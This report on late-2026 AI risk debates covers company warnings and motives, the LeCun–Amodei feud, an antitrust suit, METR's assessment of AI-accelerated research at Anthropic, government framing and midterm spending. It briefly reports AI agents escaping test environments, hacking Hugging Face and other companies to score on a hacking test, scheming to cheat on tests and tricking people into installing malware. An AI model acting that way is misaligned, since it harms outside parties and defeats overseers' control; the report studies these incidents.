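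The newcomers have been less successful at bringing into the debate people whom AI harms in ordinary ways. Even unions seldom appear in the coverage. A clerk who loses her job to software has a grievance that millions of people might share, but she is not famous and has no inside knowledge of an AI company. She usually cannot sue, as the parents did, because replacing an employee with a machine is generally legal.

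## Do warnings from AI companies serve the public or the companies?

LeCun's attack on Amodei raises the question of why a company would warn people about its own product. Some people think the executives mean what they say and know more about the danger than outsiders do. Others think the warnings advertise the product's power, invite rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, or push responsibility onto governments. A single warning can do all of these things. The motive also does not determine whether a warning is true. A drug company that discloses a side effect only to avoid lawsuits may still be right about it.

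### Do the executives believe what they say?

Amodei presents himself as more honest than his industry. In a September 2026 interview, he said the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He risked little by saying this, so it is weak evidence that he is sincere. It would be stronger evidence if his private fears matched his public warnings, or if he changed his message when the facts changed.

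Some of the companies' staff seem to be frightened in private, where publicity is unlikely to be the motive. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, cites a *Financial Times* report that people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm.

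Employees' beliefs affect what executives can say, but do not prove what executives believe. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of sought-after researchers who challenge company strategy and whose approval any deal on safety would need. An executive who privately doubted the warnings would still have a reason to repeat them, because those researchers could leave for a competitor.

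Amodei's message grew stronger as AI became more capable. In his June 2026 essay, he wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports because nothing more had seemed possible. He no longer thought these were enough, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos model. He now wanted mandatory testing and a power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The same month, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide.

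Altman's message on regulation has changed twice. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later, after an administration hostile to regulation had taken office, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. The break-in at Hugging Face may explain this most recent change. The change of government is a better explanation for the earlier one than evidence about risk, since models became more powerful between 2023 and 2025.

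### LeCun's three accusations

LeCun, who had already accused Amodei of intellectual dishonesty, told Forlini in October 2026 that Amodei was "completely deluded". In November he accused Amodei of exaggerating the danger to get competitors' models banned. These last two accusations don't fit together well, because if Amodei is deluded about the danger, he isn't deliberately exaggerating it.

Anthropic has long answered the charge of dishonesty by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. On this view, building AI is consistent with warning about it, though any developer could make the same argument about itself. A company that believed this argument should also welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone, which Amodei asked for in September.

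The argument gives Anthropic no reason to slow down alone. In February 2026 the company dropped one of its most demanding promises, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. It argued that stopping would not help if competitors carried on, which is consistent with what it says about competition. Seven months later, its chief executive called for industry-wide restraint.

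LeCun also disputes the evidence behind the warnings. He told Forlini that OpenAI's agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the company had built leaky test environments. He called such incidents entirely preventable. Amodei stressed that nobody had told the agents to attack those targets. Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI asked the agents for a high score on a hacking test and they found an unintended way to get one. If LeCun is right, better engineering will be enough to prevent such incidents, but Amodei doubts that engineers will keep up with more capable agents.

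LeCun has long criticized large language models and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he set up after leaving Meta. Both his reputation and his business would benefit if the fears about language models turned out to be exaggerated.

### Fear as advertising

The columnist Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2023 that AI companies benefit from fear of their products, because saying a technology could end the world makes it sound worth buying. In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna similarly treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two forms of the same exaggeration.

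If warnings are advertising, they should tend to accompany product news, and customers or investors should respond by buying or investing. The clearest case of a warning accompanying product news is from April 2026. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. This was a serious warning about hacking and nearly the most impressive claim the company could have made about a product. But the disclosure also drew the Trump administration into deciding which models companies could release, which few advertisers would want.

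LeCun rejects the advertising theory, although he is one of the harshest critics of the warnings. He told Forlini that executives who say AI could kill everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because they terrify the public and damage the industry. Polls support his claim about the public's fear, since most Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop. But the people who answer polls are not the companies' main customers. A bank may buy a coding tool for the same abilities that make its employees fear for their jobs. Testing the theory would require comparing companies' sales and investment before and after their warnings, and no such comparison seems to exist.

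### Rules that rivals cannot meet

Large companies can sometimes use regulation to keep smaller competitors out of a market. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to do this. Yann LeCun made a related accusation about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, a 2019 model, to make open models illegal and stay in control. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it never sought a ban. Amodei had rejected a similar charge in 2025, calling it an outrageous lie that he wanted only Anthropic to build the technology.

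Anthropic can be telling the truth about a ban and still favour rules that would hurt open developers. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that after a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can withdraw it or monitor how people use it. Three years later he wanted a power to reverse the release of unsafe models. Anthropic could comply by switching a model off on its own computers, but an open developer could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A strict version of the rule would therefore burden Anthropic's open competitors most, even if Amodei proposed it purely for safety.

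Some proposals for who should judge AI models would also give the leading companies power over newcomers. Demis Hassabis suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves, and thought the industry would probably have to fund it. Elon Musk proposed that competitors test each other's models for a week or two before release. Huamani also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who objected that "a handful of entities" must not control the process.

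The companies' lobbying record fits the theory less well. A company that wanted regulation as a barrier would push for strict laws in private as well as in public. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials for lighter obligations on models such as its own, while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill and then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

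SB 1047's cost threshold would have largely exempted small companies, so OpenAI was opposing a law that would have applied mostly to itself and its largest competitors. Large companies often favour regulation in general but resist the particular laws that would bind them, and OpenAI's opposition looks more like that than like a plan to crush small rivals. Anthropic's lobbying has been closer to its public statements. In 2025 the company endorsed a weaker California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

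### Who should act first?

Some of the executives' critics think calls for government action let companies avoid steps they could take themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, wrote that every company has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, and he kept Meta out of the talks on a slowdown. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the break-in at Hugging Face the "responsibility of OpenAI management". *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) criticised Amodei for warning too mildly, the opposite of LeCun's complaint.

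The best evidence for this suspicion would be companies asking for laws and doing nothing in the meantime, but Anthropic and OpenAI have taken some steps. Both promised to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. In September, OpenAI also paused training for a second time, after its agents escaped another test environment. But both pauses dealt with particular failures, and neither company has announced that it will slow its AI development while its competitors don't slow theirs.

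Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be safer if everyone slowed down. If that is accurate, asking a government to bind all of them is sensible, not evasive. But one of Amodei's own arguments weakens this case. ABC News quotes him as writing, about a possible agreement with China, that a slightly slower pace "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a company that is ahead of its competitors, as many people in the industry think Anthropic is.

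A report from October 2026 supports both the companies' sincerity and their critics' suspicions. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios story that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack. Citing the news site Decrypt, Herbst adds that the executives thought no law could pass yet but wanted to shape the rules that politicians would turn to afterwards. Executives who had invented the danger for publicity would have little reason to prepare for it in secret. But if the report is right, they also hope to influence their own regulation while legislators are frightened and in a hurry. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

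### The antitrust lawsuit

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to offer customers less than they would if they competed. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing AI, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) dates the alleged agreement to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals.

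The plaintiffs also cited "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July letter, as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for regulation. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their complaint that the companies had replaced "individual accountability" with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. He therefore accepted the executives' warning and used it as a reason not to trust them.

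The public record contains only weak evidence of an agreement. Altman firmly promised only to admit evaluators, which does not make a product worse. The lawsuit may still produce useful evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over internal messages. Those messages would show what executives said about the danger when they did not expect the public to read it.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He wrote in his essay that the US government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. A cartel would not normally ask the authorities for permission in public, so the request is some evidence of good faith. The waiver's effect would depend on how narrow it was. If companies could only compare ways of testing for dangerous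 abilities, customers would lose little. But Amodei also wanted the companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

### Where the companies disagree

Huamani's survey of executives' statements, from the week after Amodei's essay, shows how far the industry was from a common position.

| Executive | Company | Position on a coordinated slowdown |
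|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | For joint limits, with help from governments |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | For pacing, though progress would still be rapid |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | For Amodei's general direction, with details to work out |
| Elon Musk | SpaceXAI | For |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | For deliberate pacing, if many countries and fields take part |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Against; each company should make its own models safe |
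| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Against; market forces are enough |

Commercial interest explains some of these positions. Nvidia sells the chips that companies train AI on, so it would lose sales if they trained less. But Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies that were behind the leaders, and they took opposite sides. A company that is behind could support a slowdown because it would have time to catch up, or oppose one because it would be kept behind. Since a critic can find a selfish motive for either position, finding one proves little.

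In November the argument turned to whether people should let highly capable AI make decisions for them. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions, and also mentioned an old slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

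Anthropic's competitors had already begun to distance themselves from this idea without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them thought it would be good. Some of the Anthropic employees in the report may therefore have been predicting a handover that they did not welcome.

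Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where AI would make better decisions.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei answered on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and as saying that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin,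 2026) reports that he thought letting AI govern was a terrible idea but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks deals with most of the remarks Mills had collected, because automatic braking, for example, is only a task. It deals less well with the imagined economy, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

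Amodei then accused rival executives of positioning themselves for commercial and political gain. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed about the slogans, although he had criticised Anthropic in September for treating Claude too much like a person.

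Every side in this dispute had a commercial interest. Anthropic had offered its shares to the public the week before, and their price was falling. Most Americans distrusted AI executives, so a competitor could gain by appearing to be the company that would keep people in charge. Promises of human control can therefore be advertising, just as warnings can. The public could test Amodei's complaint by checking whether the companies that make such promises build more human approval into their products.

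### Outsiders depend on what companies disclose

The companies hold much of the evidence on how dangerous AI is becoming, including results from unreleased models. One of the most important questions is how much AI is speeding up AI development. The evaluation organisation METR studied this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

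METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index that combines many benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure was only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

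METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A company would give this reason whether it feared a race or wanted to protect its trade secrets. Outsiders cannot tell which motive was stronger without seeing what Anthropic removed.

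The arrangement still gave the public more than Anthropic's word. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any findings depended on it. It was also free to criticise the company, and in May it had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it said that they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

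The review also shows how a company can frame evidence that only it holds. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that this version called the figure more likely too high than too low, then added that the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both "less than two" and "roughly two" describe 1.97 accurately, but the first sounds reassuring and the second sounds like a warning, and the public would have had only the first without METR's access.

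Even outside evaluators work on terms that the company has agreed to. Contact with them can also be risky for employees, if Tomek Korbak is right about why OpenAI dismissed him. The redactions also limit public debate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's assessment as a sign that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help. A sceptic would need the same internal data to refute this reading, and a journalist would need it to decide whether to put the claim in a headline.

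## How do politicians and officials frame the risk?

Governments, unlike journalists, can order AI companies to hand over internal data. The data they ask for depends partly on what they think the danger is. In 2023, governments at an international summit warned of catastrophe. In 2025, the American vice president told attendees at another summit to think about opportunity instead. In 2026, the American government described AI mainly as a contest with China, although it had also begun deciding which models companies could release.

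### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A few days before, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech, while telling people not to lose sleep over it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but does not mention extinction. The signatories thought such harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

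In Entman's terms, this was a fuller frame than the extinction statement, which had named only a problem. The governments attributed the risk to the fact that nobody fully understood what the models could do. They proposed some mild remedies, including safety testing by developers and shared research, but no limit on development. They also called bias, privacy and fairness "critically important" and asked for a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The text was broad enough to suit both China and the United States, and both agreed to it. In London the same week, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, argued that when a faulty algorithm causes an elderly man to lose his health cover, that is existential for him.

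France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety". US Vice President JD Vance pointed out the change and told the delegates, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. The future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", he said, as quoted in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented his attack on "excessive regulation" as a rebuke to Europe and a sign of a "three-way rift" over the technology.

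The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Days later Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from the institute's work. The British government now spoke of the risk in terms of crime and national security.

Between the two summits, the American government changed and the fear of losing investment to other countries grew, but there was little sign that AI had become safer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how international meetings moved from safety towards "sovereignty, investment, and adoption", even as new models drew attention back to the risks.

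### Washington and the race with China

The Trump administration's tone changed before the warnings of summer 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic disclosed what its Mythos model could do to widely used software. Until then, Bullock writes, officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security and had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws. Hacking fits easily into a national security frame, so an official who dismissed talk of extinction could still worry about a tool that breaks into banks and power stations.

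On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI, reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some guardrails but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The best-known warnings that week had come from the heads and employees of American AI companies. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies also dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

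Trump also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. That follows if the danger is an enemy with better AI, but a model that its own developer cannot control would be just as dangerous in American hands. His point about China is stronger against a slowdown that binds only American companies. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would agree on limits first, so China might have faced none for a time.

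Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies must now use the new name, or "SI", in official communications. Campaigners and two members of Congress had used almost the same word, "superintelligence", for something that does not yet exist and that they wanted to ban. If people adopt the official usage, a ban on superintelligence will sound like a ban on existing AI, such as chatbots and spam filters. It is unclear whether anyone in the White House intended this.

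The White House's "super intelligence" executive order came out of a summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord with the administration. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

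The administration has done more about safety than speeches such as Vance's in Paris suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the force gave frontier AI companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current practice as, in effect, approval before release.

China's leaders describe the same competition differently. In July 2025, three days after the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He presented unequal access as the danger, and proposed that countries share the technology and cooperate through an international organisation. This suited China, whose companies could not freely buy the best American chips, just as talk of winning suits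 the United States, which is ahead. Trump's argument depends on whether China would accept limits on its own models, and Li's speech is weak evidence on that question.

### What legislators say they fear

State legislators who sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California took the opposite view from the president. On 3 September 2026, before he had given his view, they published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They cited reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and wrote that these "should serve as a warning shot to us all".

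The five sponsors had written some of the strictest AI laws in the country, yet they addressed their main demand to companies. They wanted every frontier laboratory to join a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify, because they expected the technology to move faster than governments. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Fifteen days after their statement, the subscribers who sued four AI companies argued that such coordination was illegal. The statement appeared nine days before Amodei's essay and has much in common with it, but nothing shows that he drew on it. Both adopted the language of pacing that the companies' employees had used in July.

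By December, Congress was discussing three proposals on frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. The powers these proposals would create show which dangers their sponsors have in mind.

| Danger | Power or duty in the proposal | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
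| A company releases a dangerous model | Evaluation, and government power to block the model | All three |
| A model does something its developer did not intend and harms outsiders | Developer is liable | SAFE AI Act |
| AI improves itself faster than people can supervise | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and required human oversight | SAFE AI Act |

"Pacing the Frontier" described the last danger in July. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to address it directly. In the spring of 2023, mostly researchers and campaigners had raised this danger, but now it was in draft legislation with a Republican co-author.

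The sponsors of a proposed bipartisan AI safety bill hardly talk about extinction. In a press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs speaks of threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says companies should show that "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards. Although they are promoting the same bill, Jacobs describes a dangerous industry while Maloy describes ordinary product checks. Neither mentions China, jobs or electricity bills.

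### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

Candidates talked mostly about data centres. AI companies were building them in small towns, and people in both parties worried about farmland, water and electricity bills. Trump kept supporting data centres while politicians in both parties distanced themselves from them, according to Superville and Tang. Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI, according to the headline of *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

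In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Two political groups funded by the AI industry supported Graham, who lost. On the same night, voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Fear for jobs was a second theme. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centres and AI systems "no one asked for" that might take their jobs. Some Republican advertising presented regulation as the threat instead. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would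 regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican senator the group supported lost his seat, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026).

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Stan describes two main networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans:

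- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated non-profit organisation, on condition that the money does not go to elections.

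Some donors to the AI super PAC Leading the Future are hard for the public to identify. The group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of this was spent for or against Alex Bores, who was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th district and later signed the state sponsors' statement. Stan gives slightly higher figures, more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. Bores came second even though his supporters spent almost twice as much as his opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had not rejected the issue. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate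 the issue of AI".

After that primary, the industry's groups became cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

| Race | What AI-funded groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
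| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
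| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

The figures come from White, except the higher one for South Carolina, which comes from Stan. Republicans lost every race in the table, whichever side had paid to help or hurt them. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Marques, whom it had supported, also lost. Party explains these results better than AI does. Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, though they were ahead for other reasons too.

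Some published totals make the industry's defeat look larger than it was. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that cryptocurrency and AI groups had together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by the morning after the election. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Senate race in Ohio, which leaves less than $11 million for everything else. Win rates, by contrast, make the industry look more successful than it was. White shows that one cryptocurrency network claimed 86 wins in 93 races but won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

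The same caution applies to groups that favour regulation. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomorrow Together, won all six races it entered, but this means little unless we know how close those races were expected to be. The newsletter also admits that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. That admission is somewhat more credible because the newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, would like AI to have been a deciding election issue.

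### Did officials lead public attention or follow it?

Legislators began talking about AI more at about the time the public did. Stanford University's AI Index found 1,247 mentions of AI in the proceedings of national legislatures in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, and Baumann and colleagues saw a similar rise in the Swiss parliament. Annual totals can't show whether legislators or the public started first. They also can't show how legislators framed the risk, because a speech about a new computer factory counts the same as a warning of catastrophe.

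Witness lists for hearings show whom legislators wanted to hear from and exactly when. Senators called Altman in May 2023 and, soon after the extinction statement, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell that July. In September 2025 they called bereaved parents. But the majority party decides which hearings to hold, so if the witnesses change when Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, the election may be the reason. To tell whether politicians lead or follow news coverage, researchers would have to sort speeches by month and by the harm they mention, then compare them with counts of news coverage.

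The dates of the American bills suggest that work on some of them began before the events that might seem to have prompted them. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had published a draft by 4 June 2026, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face became known. They introduced its core as the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, which is fast for Congress on any subject, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing AI models on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the break-in (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He can hardly have written it in response to the admission. On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce another bill within a week.

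A small number of legislators were already working on AI when mass attention arrived, although researchers had been giving warnings for years and Mythos had alarmed officials in April. The legislators' work had not led to much: eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Public attention may have had more effect on what legislators dared to propose. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". The break-in, the September warnings and an election that the Democrats won all came between June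 and December, and the dates alone cannot show how much each contributed.

Politicians give different explanations. Beyer credits "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts", while Jacobs says Americans are rightly concerned. The Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran was the most open about following voters. In an article for Transformer in December, he argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer people's worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

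President Trump is the clearest case of an official who did not follow public opinion. He rejected an AI slowdown that most Americans wanted, and he continued to support data centres through an election in which his party lost Congress.

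## Does talk of extinction crowd out other AI harms?

In 2023 Kamala Harris objected to a narrow use of the word "existential", giving the example of an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Many critics go further and argue that warnings of extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. The same month Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a "ghost story" that drew attention away from what regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, said that playing down existing harms diverts resources and legislators'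 attention.

Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. One said that such stories are easy to tell, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies, but some executives object to it too. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called long debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time. A company that builds powerful models may prefer rules on fake images to limits on training, so it can also have an interest in steering debate away from extinction.

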